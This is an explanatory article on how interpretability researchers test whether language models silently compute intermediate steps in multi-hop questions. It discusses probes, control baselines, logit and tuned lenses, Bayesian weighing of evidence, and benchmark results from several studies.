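# What Counts as Evidence of Intermediate Reasoning Inside a Language Model

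## What it means for a model to take an unspoken step

An intermediate step in a language model is a value that the model works out on the way to its answer but does not write down. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper by researchers at Anthropic, gives the example of the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". A capable model completes it with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the sentence nor the answer, though most people would reach the answer by thinking of a spider and then of its legs. Researchers call this a two-hop question because its answer combines two facts (spiders spin webs, and spiders have eight legs), and they call the spider the bridge entity. Whether the model's own computation includes anything that could be called "spider" is a question for mechanistic interpretability, the branch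 of AI research that examines the computations inside a neural network as well as its outputs.

Interest in the question has grown because models now do more without writing anything down. A model that reasons in writing produces a chain of thought, which people can read and check. Without one, older models mostly failed at chaining facts. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Ryan Greenblatt (2026) had models answer immediately. One two-hop question asked which element has the atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. OpenAI's GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-hop questions right, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. Gemini's questions were followed by filler, a meaningless count from 1 to 300, and its score without the filler was 46%. Gemini 3 Pro's written reasoning also can't be turned off, so Greenblatt used a workaround and allows a small chance that some of that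 reasoning still took place, hidden from view.

Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that reasoning without a chain of thought improves as the model gets better at predicting text. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for this link. Still, we can't assume that any given model can do two-hop reasoning silently. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with up to 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text (a token is a word or a piece of one) on one of the simplest possible two-hop questions. The prompt gave three birth years and three statements that two people share a birth year, then asked for a birth year. Guessing gets a third of these questions right. Only the largest transformers, the standard type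 of language model, got about half right, and they lost most of that advantage when the prompt also included 500 tokens of background text.

### Inside a forward pass

A transformer splits its input into tokens and runs them through a stack of layers. Each run over the text so far, called a forward pass, produces a score for every token that could come next. At each token position the model keeps a vector, typically a list of several thousand numbers, called the residual stream. At the start, the vector for a token such as "webs" encodes little more than which token it is. Each layer then computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them.

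Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, write the work of one layer as a sum. If h stands for the vectors coming in, the vectors going out are

h + A(h) + M(h + A(h))

where A is the layer's attention module and M its multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. (The formula leaves out a rescaling operation.) Attention carries information between positions, in these models only from earlier tokens to later ones. The MLP works on each position separately and often does the retrieving of stored facts. After the last layer the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a fixed output matrix, and the product is the list of scores. In the spider sentence the final position is the word "is", and "8" comes out on top.

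If the model does work in steps, the forward pass would go roughly like this. At "webs", attention brings in information from the earlier tokens "animal" and "spins", and an MLP adds a vector for spider to the residual stream. Attention in a later layer carries that vector to the position of "is", where a still later MLP reads it together with "number of legs" and adds a vector that the output matrix turns into a high score for "8". The details could differ a good deal, but the architecture fixes the order. A component can read only what earlier components have written, so the spider vector has to be in the residual stream before any part of the model can look up how many legs a spider has.

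The idea of "a vector for spider" usually rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the working assumption that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. An activation is the vector a model holds at some layer and position. If v is the spider direction and h is an activation, then under this hypothesis their dot product (the sum of the products of their matching entries) measures how strongly h represents spider, and adding a multiple of v to h makes spider stronger. Real activations have thousands of entries, but a simplified example with three could use v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h = (2, 1, 5). The spider strength is then 1.2 + 0.8 + 0 = 2. Adding three times v to h gives (3.8, 3.4, 5), which raises the spider strength to 5 and leaves the third entry, which may encode something else, unchanged.

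In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda argues from first principles for expecting models to represent intermediate concepts as directions. If a model computes "(3 + 4) * 2" in serial steps, seven has to exist somewhere between input and output, and it has to pass through the residual stream because that is the bottleneck between layers. If many parts of the model write a concept and many others read it, using a single consistent direction is efficient, much as programmers agree on a common interface. Nanda allows for other arrangements, and expects no shared direction for a concept that just one part writes and just one other reads. The evidence for the hypothesis that concepts are directions is mixed. Barez and colleagues point to directions that researchers have found and used to change behaviour, but also to concepts that networks represent in curved or scattered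 ways, and conclude that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings. A search for a spider direction can therefore find nothing in a model that represents spider in some other form.

### Four claims about the spider

"The model worked out that the animal was a spider" can mean at least four things, and they need different evidence:

1. The answer is right. The model completes the sentence with "8".
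2. The activations encode the step. Someone with access to the residual stream can recover "spider" from it.
3. The model uses the step. It says "8" because of the spider in its activations.
4. Researchers know the algorithm. They can say which parts of the model produce spider, which parts read it, and how the leg count comes out.

A right answer shows that the model can get from the sentence to "8", but very little about how. It does not show that the model does so in two stages. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) gives a theoretical construction in which a single-layer transformer answers questions of any fixed number of hops with no written steps. Such a model has no second layer to read what the first one wrote. With N entities and R relations, the network needs either an MLP whose width grows as N times R, or vectors whose length grows as R to the power of the number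 of hops (times the logarithm of N). With ten relations, each further hop multiplies that length by ten, but the construction is still plausible for two hops in a large network.

Encoding adds that the value is present in the model's activations. The Anthropic researchers found "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a readout, which is any method that turns an activation into something a person can read without changing the model's run. But models also encode a lot of information that they don't end up using. In Nanda's example, "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a model has already looked up both basketball and Chicago by the time it has processed "Jordan", although the words that ask about sport come later. Chicago then stays in the residual stream but doesn't contribute to the answer. "Spider" might likewise be present only because texts about webs tend to mention spiders.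 Models show a similar problem on actual two-hop questions, where they often retrieve the correct bridge entity but their higher layers then fail to use it, according to the earlier studies that *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews.

The claim that a model uses an intermediate step is causal, so supporting it requires an intervention, meaning a change to the activations during the forward pass. In the Anthropic experiment, replacing spider with ant in the activations changed the answer from "8" to "6". This kind of result shows that the answer depends on what the experimenters changed, but explaining how it depends on that would require knowing the algorithm.

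Nanda makes the same distinction between "variable" interpretability, which finds the values a model stores, and "algorithm" interpretability, which finds how the model computes them. He classes the Anthropic paper's main technique as variable interpretability. To describe an algorithm, one would want something like what Barez and colleagues call a circuit, a subgraph of the model's computation whose nodes are components or represented concepts and whose edges show what passes between them. For the spider sentence, that means identifying the components that write "spider" at "webs", those that carry it to "is" and those that convert it into a number. One would also want to know whether the same components handle a sentence about the animal that makes honey.

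Each of the four claims is harder to establish than the one before, but they are not strictly nested. A model could infer "spider", use it, and still answer "6" because it is wrong about spiders, so use does not require a right answer. Use does require that the concept be encoded in some form, though a given readout may miss it. The word "feature" can also hide the difference between encoding and use, because Barez and colleagues define it as a structure in the activations that both predicts a concept and has a causal bearing on it. By that definition, a readout alone is not enough to show that a model has a "spider feature".

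### What else could produce "8"

The account to be tested is that the model inferred spider and then looked up its legs. It has three main rivals.

A model can also answer from a memorised link between question and answer. Webs and eight legs appear together in countless texts about spiders, and training may have linked them directly. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes "shortcut neurons" that encode a direct link between the first and last entities of a chain. It also describes work in which models formed a hidden representation of the bridge entity (here, the spider) when they reasoned in steps, but not when the question allowed a shortcut. Researchers can block this route by teaching a model invented facts that no text has put together, as in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024).

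Greenblatt left out questions about "the 17th US president" because that phrase is so common that a model can treat it as another name for Andrew Johnson, which makes a two-hop question closer to a one-hop question. "The animal that spins webs" may similarly be another name for spider. If so, the model would still encode spider and use it, but it would not have had to reason to get there.

The next rival explanation is that the model finds two associations in parallel and adds them. Nanda illustrates it with the capital of the country that makes champagne. The model might associate champagne with France in a general way, separately register that the answer should be a capital city, and get Paris from the sum, without ever settling on France and then looking up its capital. For the spider sentence, suppose, with invented scores, that "spins webs" adds 3 points to "silk" and 2 to "8", while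 "number of legs" adds 4 to "4" and 3 each to "6" and "8". The totals are 5 for "8", 4 for "4", and 3 for "silk" and "6". The correct answer scores highest, though no step came before any other. A transformer needs no extra mechanism for this addition, since every layer adds its output to the same running sum.

Success on unfamiliar questions does not by itself rule out a shortcut. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) describes a small change to training that let transformers answer two-hop questions outside the range of their training examples. The change was an extra task in which each bridge entity maps to itself. Their solution fits in one layer, and the paper classifies it as a shortcut pattern rather than step-by-step reasoning.

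The remaining alternative explanation, the answer confound, is that the supposed intermediate is partly the answer itself. If the direction for spider happens to overlap with the direction for "8", and the direction for ant with the direction for "6", then replacing spider with ant adds some "6" directly. The experiment would succeed without the model ever looking up a leg count. This explanation resembles the addition story, but it requires only that each animal's vector point in a somewhat similar direction to its answer's vector, with no separate contribution from "number of legs".

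Set against the evidence, the accounts come apart less than one might hope:

| Account | Model says "8" | Readout finds "spider" | Exchanging spider for ant gives "6" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider inferred, then legs looked up | expected | expected | expected |
| Memorised link | expected | possible, as a by-product | not expected |
| Two associations added | expected | likely, since webs suggest spiders | possible |
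| Spider vector contains some "8" | expected | expected | expected |

### How much a result should change one's mind

A result is evidence for one account over a rival to the extent that it is more likely under that account. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the result's probability if the account is true by its probability if the rival is true. Multiplying the odds before seeing the result by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. The answer "8" has a probability near 1 in every row of the table, so its ratio is about 1 and it barely changes the odds.

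The numbers in this example are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose a readout finds "spider" with probability 0.9 if the model works stepwise and 0.6 if it uses a memorised shortcut, a ratio of 1.5. The second figure is high because of by-products like Chicago in the Jordan sentence; someone who put more weight on the finding that models skip the bridge entity when they take a shortcut would set it lower. Suppose also that swapping spider for ant succeeds with probability 0.7 if the model works stepwise, since interventions are crude and often fail, and 0.1 if it uses the shortcut, a ratio of 7. Someone who starts at even odds and sees both results ends up with odds of 1 × 1.5 × 7, or 10.5 to 1, which is a probability of about 0.91. Nearly all of the increase comes from the intervention, which alone would have given 0.875, while the readout alone would have given 0.6.

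Failed tests also change the probability, but by different amounts than successful ones. A readout that finds nothing has probability 0.1 under stepwise work and 0.4 under the shortcut, a ratio of 0.25, which lowers even odds to a probability of 0.2. On these figures, a failed readout is much stronger evidence against an inner step than a successful one is for it. If the readout finds "spider" but the exchange then fails, the ratios are 1.5 and 0.3 / 0.9, and the probability falls from 0.5 to a third.

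Multiplying the two ratios is valid only if the results are independent given each hypothesis, meaning that someone who already knew which account was true could not use the first result to better predict the second. Experimenters can easily break this condition by using the same spider vector to read and to intervene. A flaw in that vector, such as some "8" mixed into it, then affects both results, and the product overstates the evidence.

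The starting odds matter too, and they should depend on the model. For models like the 8-billion-parameter ones in *Physics of Language Models*, which hardly beat guessing on a very simple two-hop question, odds of 1 to 9 might be generous. Starting from those odds, the same two results would raise the probability to only about 0.54.

Finally, the ratio of 7 compares stepwise reasoning with only one rival, the memorised link, which gives the exchange a 0.1 probability of success. If spider's vector contains some "8", the exchange might well succeed with probability 0.6, and the ratio against that rival is 0.7 / 0.6, or less than 1.2. Someone who finds the two rivals equally plausible should average their probabilities, which gives the exchange a 0.35 probability of success if the model does not work stepwise. The ratio then drops from 7 to 2, and the final probability that the model works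 stepwise drops from 0.91 to 0.75, even though the experimental result is the same. Adding the parallel associations as a third rival would probably lower the final probability again.

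## Choosing questions that a shortcut cannot answer

A memorised link would also produce "8", so researchers make a right answer more informative by choosing questions on which memory and guessing would usually fail. As an invented example, suppose a model that works in steps gets a certain kind of question right 60% of the time and a model that guesses does so 5% of the time. A right answer then favours working in steps over guessing by a likelihood ratio of 12, compared with about 1 for the spider sentence.

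Building such a test set mostly means removing questions. The builder first asks the model for each fact separately, such as which animal spins webs and how many legs a spider has. If the model gets either one wrong, failure on the combined question may only reflect the missing fact, and success would suggest a shortcut. The builder then removes questions whose subject and answer occur together in training text, which would eliminate the spider sentence. Finally, the builder blanks out part of each question and drops those the model still gets right. A model given only "The official language of the country where ... was born is" might answer "English" and often be correct.

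These filters don't rule out every shortcut. AI companies rarely publish their training text, so outsiders have to search public collections of documents and hope that they are similar enough. A model can also get from champagne to Paris by adding two associations, one from each half of the question, even if no document mentions champagne and Paris together. This shortcut fails when either half is blanked out, so the champagne question could pass the last filter as well.

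### SOCRATES

In November 2024 Sohee Yang and colleagues used filters of this kind to build SOCRATES, a set of two-hop questions, and tested 41 language models on it. One example is "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?" The intermediate step is the year, 1984, and the answer is the United States. Their main measure was the composition rate, the share of questions a model answers correctly without writing anything down first, counting only questions for which it knows both single facts.

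Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which were among the strongest models of the time, had average composition rates of 8.4% and 7.6%, counting only questions for which the model could recall both facts. The rates varied widely with the type of intermediate step. The best models composed the facts about 80% of the time when the bridge entity was a country and about 5% of the time when it was a year.

An average over such different rates depends heavily on the mix of questions. A model with those two rates would score 8.75% on a test with nineteen year questions for each country question, and 42.5% on an even split. So the claim "this model can do two-hop reasoning" is too broad, and a model with a low overall score may still perform the inner step reliably for some kinds of question. It is less clear why countries are easier. Texts mention countries in connection with many other things, which may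 give models more practice at using a country as an intermediate step, but may also leave more indirect associations that the filters miss.

### What recent models can do

Greenblatt's questions in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* make most associations useless by routing the chain of reasoning through a number. For example, Greenblatt asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. Rubidium is element 37, and the 1937 winner was Roger Martin du Gard. Texts about rubidium are unlikely to mention French novelists, and it is hard to see how "rubidium" could make du Gard's name a more likely answer except through the number 37.

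Greenblatt also checked that the failures weren't simply due to missing knowledge. Claude Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of the single facts right, and 96.8% of the chained questions when it could reason in writing. Without written reasoning, it did worse than the older Claude Opus 4, which got 31% of the two-hop questions and 7% of the three-hop questions right. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop questions right. Every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions.

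Greenblatt chose question types with many possible answers, so that always giving the most common one would score below 5%. We can use that limit to correct for guessing. If a model composes the facts on a share t of the questions and guesses on the rest with success rate g, its accuracy is t + (1 − t)g. With g at 5%, Gemini's accuracy of 60% gives a t of about 58%, so guessing adds very little to its score. GPT-4's accuracy of 9.7% gives a t of about 5%, so half its score could be luck. The number of options matters even more when the prompt lists them. The birth-year test in *Physics of Language Models* used three people because guessing between two would have scored 50%.

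The difficulty seems to lie in chaining facts that the model has to recall from its weights. When Greenblatt put tables of all the relevant facts into the prompt and repeated the tables and the question, Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly, and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. Models were also better at adding the answers to several separate questions than at following a chain of the same length. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro correctly gave the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death in all 128 attempts. A harder question asks for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube (76 + 6, so lead). Gemini answered this correctly 80% of the time with filler tokens, and Opus 4.5 never did.

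The choice of facts also changes the scores. On a subset with better-known facts, Opus 4 rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60% to 53%, which Greenblatt tentatively attributes to Gemini's unusually good recall of award winners. The difference between scores on SOCRATES and Greenblatt's test is therefore not a precise measure of progress, although GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro did answer the same questions.

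Newer models can do more hops. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, an informal study from September 2026, puts the limit at roughly four to five hops for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, even when one or more of them needs a fairly rare fact, and at two to three for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The study has no error bars, but its author is very confident that the questions had not leaked into the training text. Leakage is a growing problem for all such tests, and Greenblatt took the datasets for the Euler-style questions offline to limit it.

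*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, also from September 2026, takes a broader measure. It estimates how long people need for tasks that the model completes half the time without written reasoning. For Astra, that is probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. Earlier in 2026, the same team had expected models to reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra clearly improved on several kinds of task, including looking up chains of facts. The estimate is rough partly because the tests have become too easy. The post reports that Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of its 37 benchmarks, while GPT-5.5 did so on 4.

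### What a model needs from training

Researchers who train a small model from scratch can know exactly which chains it saw in training, but nobody outside the company can know this about a commercial model. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, invented 500 people connected by 20 relations, such as "instructor" and "teacher". They trained the smallest version of GPT-2 on all the single facts plus a sample of chained questions ("Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?"), then tested it on chained questions it had not seen.

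The model learned to answer chains of two, three and four hops almost perfectly, but only when trained on enough examples. The chains started from 100 of the people, so there were 100 × 20 × 20 = 40,000 possible two-hop questions, and each further hop multiplied the number by 20. The table gives the smallest training set, among the sizes tried, that gave the model more than 80% accuracy.

| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Share of all possible |
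|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

The number of training examples rises tenfold with each hop, while the share of all possible questions they cover halves. With four hops, the model answers correctly on a space of questions eight times the size of its training set, so it is doing much more than storing the chains it sees. The transition is also abrupt, as accuracy was only 6.3% with a million four-hop examples.

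Yao and colleagues attributed the large amount of training data needed to the number of combinations of relations. When they allowed just one relation in each of the first two positions of a four-hop chain, 20,000 examples were enough. Teaching the model two-hop questions first, then three-hop and then four-hop ones, cut the four-hop requirement from 2,000,000 examples to 100,000. These numbers come from small models and artificial facts, so they are not estimates for a frontier model, though the researchers found that GPT-2 models of up to 770 million parameters also needed large amounts of data.

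The need for depth is harder to pin down. When the authors changed activations inside the four-hop model, the first bridge entity mattered mostly in the first layer, the second in the next two, and later ones further up. They also proved a lower bound on the number of layers L that a transformer needs for k hops:

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

Here p is the number of bits of precision, d is the length of the vectors and H is the number of attention heads per layer. The proof treats the model as two parties, one holding the relations and the other the starting person. Because a transformer reads from left to right, anything it computes about the relations can reach later tokens only through a limited number of attention outputs. If those outputs can't hold enough bits to distinguish all possible chains, the model must fail on some of them. The proof assumes that the starting person doesn't affect where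 the model attends. It covers the worst case, since some sets of relations allow shortcuts.

For a fixed model, the lower bound on the number of layers grows in proportion to the number of hops, but for realistic models it is tiny. The smallest GPT-2 has vectors of length 768 and 12 heads per layer, so with 16 bits of precision the bound's denominator is about 1.2 million. The bound would not rule out a single layer until the chain had more than a million hops. The measurements are good evidence that the model tested looked up its entities in sequence, but the theorem does not show that every model must do so for a two-hop question.

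Practice at chaining facts also matters. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* trained an eight-layer transformer on a full set of single facts, only some of which also appeared in two-hop training questions. The model learned to chain facts in new combinations if the second fact had appeared in such questions, even when the first had not. But if the second fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance however long training went on, although the model knew both facts. The paper's explanation is that lower layers had always retrieved that fact's answer during training, so the upper layers only had to output it and never practised looking it up from an internal bridge entity.

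In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, language models including GPT-4o failed to chain two invented facts that researchers had just taught them, but could succeed when one fact was invented and the other was natural. This may be because natural facts, unlike invented ones, have probably appeared in many chains during training. A model that regularly chains natural facts might therefore still fail a test that uses invented ones.

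### Telling a shortcut from the inside

Filtering leaves a few questions on which a right answer is stronger evidence of intermediate reasoning. On ordinary questions, some of a model's answers may come from intermediate steps and others from shortcuts, and filtering does not tell them apart. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for an internal sign that would do so in *Unveiling Internal Reasoning Modes in LLMs*.

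They first built two sets of questions for each of eight models. The shortcut set held questions that the model could still answer with the subject or a relation masked. The latent-reasoning set held questions that passed the shortcut filters, had a single answer, and led the model to the expected bridge entity when it reasoned in writing. For Meta's Llama 2 7B, 1,878 of 4,728 two-hop questions went into the shortcut set, 328 went into the latent-reasoning set, and the rest met neither standard.

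The sign comes from the logit lens, which applies the model's final output matrix to an activation from an earlier layer to give each token a score. At the last token of the subject ("Picchu" in a question about the language of the country where Machu Picchu is located), the researchers took the 1,000 highest-scoring tokens. They measured the share of these that appeared in Wikipedia passages about the bridge entity, Peru, and the share that appeared in passages about the answer, Spanish. The Attribute Rate Ratio, or ARR, is the logarithm of the first share divided by the second. They counted a positive value as latent reasoning and anything else as a shortcut.

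In Llama 2 7B, the average shares on latent-reasoning questions were 58% for the bridge and 38% for the answer, for an ARR of about 0.42. On shortcut questions they were 5% and 35%, for an ARR of about −1.95. The researchers then trained the model further on text in which subjects and answers appeared together. On the latent-reasoning questions, the bridge's share dropped to 27% while the answer's stayed almost the same, which made the ARR negative. A model can apparently lose an intermediate step, or at least the trace of one, once a shortcut is available.

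ARR put about 90% of the questions into the right set, but its latent-reasoning label was less reliable. For Llama 2 7B, it correctly labelled 288 of the 328 latent-reasoning questions (87.8%), but it also gave that label to 182 questions, or 9.7%, of the much larger shortcut set. As a result, only 61% of the questions it labelled as latent reasoning belonged in that set. Behavioural filters produced both sets, so a high score means that ARR agrees with the filters, which could be wrong about what the model did. The paper acknowledges that its validation is indirect and that written reasoning may not match how the model reached its answer internally.

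### An arithmetic test

Arithmetic avoids some of the trouble with facts, because the researcher can list every question. For example, (a + b) × c + d gives 20 × 20 × 9 × 9 = 32,400 questions when a and b run from 1 to 20 and c and d from 1 to 9. Suppose a model answers 95% of them correctly without writing out any steps.

The model could not have reached that score by guessing from part of the question. If it ignored d, nine answers would be equally likely, and it could be right at most 11% of the time. The limit is also 11% if it ignored c, and 5% if it ignored a or b. A general-purpose model is also unlikely to have reached the score from memory. Even if its training text contained 3,000 of the expressions with their answers, recall alone would give it a score of only 9.3%. A model trained on the whole list could easily store all 32,400 answers, so the researcher would have to keep some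 questions out of training and test on those.

A score of 95% does not show that the model ever computes a + b. For (7 + 5) × 3 + 4, a model that follows the brackets gets 12, then 36, then 40. It could also multiply out the brackets, computing 7 × 3 = 21 and 5 × 3 = 15 in parallel and adding them to get 36. Or it could roughly estimate the result and separately work out the last digit, which depends only on the last digits of the four numbers. All of these methods can be right on every one of the 32,400 questions, so a larger test would not distinguish them. The value to look for inside the model is 12 rather than 36, because both exact methods produce 36.

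## Reading the step from the activations

If a model answers (7 + 5) × 3 + 4 by adding inside the brackets first, its activations should contain 12 at some point. A researcher can look for that value with a probe, a small formula that predicts a chosen value from activations. The researcher runs the model on many of the 32,400 expressions, records the activation h at one layer and position each time, and labels each recording with the true a + b. A linear probe then predicts

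w · h + k

where fitting sets the vector w and the number k to match the labels as closely as possible. If the probe also predicts a + b on expressions left out of the fitting, the sum is decodable from that layer.

Decoding the sum with a linear probe doesn't show that the model computed it, because the probe may be doing the addition. Suppose the model encodes the two inputs, a and b, along separate directions, so that w₁ · h = a and w₂ · h = b. Then (w₁ + w₂) · h = a + b, and a probe that learns w₁ + w₂ will output 12 for every expression that begins with 7 + 5, whether or not the model ever adds the numbers. Barez and colleagues warn that a probe can also fail because it is too simple for the way the model encodes the value, so low accuracy doesn't show that the value is missing.

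Probes for facts have a similar problem. A probe fitted on sentences about webs could learn to output "spider" from the word "webs" alone. To make this less likely, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* averages the model's activations for each intermediate concept over prompts that imply the concept through different clues and ask different questions about it, then subtracts the average over all the concepts. A spider direction built this way depends little on any one clue, though it may still include whatever the clues have in common.

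### Control tasks and untrained networks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself by fitting the same kind of probe to labels that the model had no reason to encode. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech, with 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can get these tags right only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. They called the difference between the probe's accuracy on the real tags and its accuracy on the random ones its selectivity.

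| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are about equally accurate on the real tags. But the large probe does almost as well on random tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence of what ELMo encodes. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because words are easier to identify from the first layer.

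A control is useful only if it accounts for the shortcut that the probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a written chain of thought would succeed. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting an activation's position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. The real probes still had a higher AUROC, which is the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure (guessing scores 0.5). Their average lead over the control was about 0.28 on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and about 0.26 on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B.

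*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises Hewitt and Liang's design. In the control task, a word like "love" is always a noun or always a verb, unlike in real language, and the best possible strategy is pure memorisation. This matters for the arithmetic probe because random labels only reveal whether a probe memorises. If a researcher gave each pair (a, b) a random label, a linear probe that had learned to add would do badly on the labels and so appear highly selective, even though it was doing the addition itself.

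A baseline from an untrained network could catch both. The researcher keeps the model's architecture, replaces its weights with random ones, and fits the same probe again. This network has learned no facts or arithmetic, but its activations still carry information about the input tokens, and its attention layers still mix earlier tokens into later positions. If the probe recovers a + b about as well from this network, its success on the trained model is no evidence that training taught the model to add. Barez and colleagues recommend making this comparison routinely. Hewitt and Liang credit Zhang and Bowman (2018) with showing that trained and random representations are easier to tell apart when the probe is fitted on little data, presumably because a probe needs fewer examples to pick up a general pattern than to memorise.

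### When a simple probe recovers a hard result

A good counterargument is that if a very simple probe reliably recovers a value that takes a lot of computation to work out, the model must have done most of that computation, because the probe couldn't have.

How hard a value is to compute depends on the probe. A linear probe that can read a, b and c can easily compute a + b, but it can only approximate (a + b) × c. Over the 32,400 expressions, the formula 5(a + b) + 21c − 105 accounts for about 91% of the variance in the product, though for 7, 5 and 3 it gives 18 instead of 36. A probe might therefore reach a correlation that high even if the model never multiplies anything. Even an exact 36 would not show that the model added first. The sum, 12, would show that, but it is also the value a probe can most easily compute by itself.

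The argument is stronger for facts. A linear probe has no built-in information about who sang "Superstition", so if it recovers Stevie Wonder from clues that were not in its fitting set, that information almost certainly came from the model.

*An experiment on hidden cognition* tested the argument directly by teaching Llama 3 8B a rule and probing the model before and after. Each prompt contained a short profile of a user and a request to explain some topic. The training taught the model to include the word "surprise" in its explanation whenever the profile met a branching condition. A man with a job met the condition if he had a doctorate, and a man without a job met it if he was married. A woman with a premium account met it if she had a secure connection, and a woman without a premium account met it if she was any age other than 45. Before this training, the best linear probe correctly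 classified 74% of profiles, only modestly better than the roughly 65% achievable by guessing from gender alone, given how often each answer occurs in the data. After the training, a linear probe at layer 13 of 32 reached 100%.

The probe was equally simple both times and the profiles came from the same distribution, so the improvement must have come from the model. Probe accuracy fell to around 90% when the model was trained to stop saying "surprise", and to about 85% after much longer training. The author was unsure how to interpret accuracy below 100%, since the model might still have been evaluating the whole rule, or only parts of it that correlate with the result.

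### The logit lens and the first large test

A probe requires someone to choose the value in advance and label examples of it. The logit lens, the readout behind the Attribute Rate Ratio, needs neither. With h for the activation, W for the output matrix and norm for the model's usual final rescaling, its formula is:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W norm(h))

The softmax turns the scores into probabilities, which rank the tokens the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing.

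The logit lens is a reasonable approximation for late layers, because few updates remain. In earlier layers, the model may store a concept along a different direction from the one the output matrix reads. As a simplified example with two dimensions, suppose a middle layer represents "spider" as (1, 0), later layers turn it into (0, 1), and the output matrix's row for "spider" is (0, 1). The logit lens gives "spider" a score of 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0 at the middle layer, although the concept is there at full strength.

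*J-Space* (2026) compares the logit lens with the later Jacobian lens on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google with 34 layers. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the middle layers, the logit lens gave ordinary continuations such as "been" and "not". It gave "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. The Jacobian lens gave "spiders" from layer 21.

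The first large study of two-hop reasoning in ordinary language models was based on the logit lens. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) published it in February, nine months before SOCRATES, as *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* They released TwoHopFact, a set of 45,595 two-hop prompts, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", covering 52 combinations of relations. They tested Meta's LLaMA 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

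The first-hop test takes the activation at the end of the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'" and uses the logit lens to get the probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder". It then repeats the measurement with the song changed to "Thriller". The probability was higher with the right song in about 70% of cases, against 50% by chance. Comparing two prompts is better than looking at a single readout because any general tendency to output "Stevie" affects both. But the comparison counts a tiny increase the same as a large one, and the first token could also be the start of "Stevie Nicks".

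For the second hop, Yang and colleagues adjusted the activation to raise the probability of Stevie Wonder. In about 60% of cases, this moved the model's output towards what it would say to "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". Both effects occurred in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. They described the evidence as substantial for the first hop and moderate for the second. But if the two hops succeeded independently, at rates of 70% and 60%, both would succeed in 42% of cases, which is about what was found. On average, the results don't show that the two hops form a chain.

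The results varied widely around the averages, as they do in SOCRATES. For up to 23% of the types of question, both effects occurred more than 80% of the time. Evidence for the first hop also became clearer as the models grew, while evidence for the second stayed about the same. Yang and colleagues suggested that this might reflect a basic limit of the architecture or training. Later models chain facts well, so it now looks more like a limit of the models they tested, or of measuring one position at a time.

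### Why the tuned lens skips ahead

The tuned lens is designed to correct the logit lens's mismatch between layers. For each layer, it learns a linear map and a bias (an added constant vector), trained so that the readout matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. It therefore predicts the output better than other lenses at every depth.

The tuned lens is trained to produce the model's final prediction as early as possible, which is the wrong goal for finding intermediate steps. In the spider sentence, the final prediction is "8". The lens isn't rewarded for showing "spider" on the way, and if the middle layers contain any hint that the answer is a small number, it will use it. The Anthropic researchers compared the lenses on a question whose answer was "red" and whose intermediate step was Mars. The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive depths.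 The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the way through the model onwards, with "Mars" lower at some layers.

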